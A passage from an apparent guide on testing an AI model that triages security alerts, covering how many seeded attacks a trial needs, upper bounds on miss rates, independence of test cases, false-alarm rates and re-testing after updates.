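A company that receives 1,000 alerts a month would need two and a half years to collect 30,000. It would then have to find the 300 attacks among them, and reviewing every alert at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. If the company instead inserted 25 attacks a week, it would have 300 in 12 weeks.

The number of attacks a trial needs depends on the decision it will inform. Begimher and colleagues put the miss rate of human analysts at 10 to 15%. A company whose own analysts miss attacks at about that rate could show that a model is probably no worse by testing it on only 30 attacks, provided the model misses none. The company would need far more attacks to justify closing alerts that no person has read, if it can tolerate only a 1% miss rate.

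With one miss in 300 attacks, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need about 470 attacks with only one miss to bring the bound back to 1%. It should decide on the number of attacks in advance, because adding attacks until the result looks good would make the bound unreliable.

The formula also holds only if the attacks are independent and resemble those the company will face. If staff make 30 small variations on each of ten attacks, the model may catch all or none of the variations on a given attack. The trial then contains only ten independent results, and even with no misses the upper bound is about 26%. Ten more kinds of attack would be much more informative than another 300 variations.

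False alarms are much easier to measure, because harmless alerts are plentiful. If the model flags 20 of 400 randomly chosen harmless alerts, its false alarm rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

The company should repeat the trial whenever the model or its instructions, search tools or logs change. To save time, it can keep the settled cases, with the records as they stood at the time, and run each new version on them first. If the old version caught all 300 attacks and the new one misses six, the company has a good reason to delay the update. A clean result on the old cases is less reassuring, especially if staff have adjusted the model's instructions to suit those cases, so each repeat also needs some new attacks.
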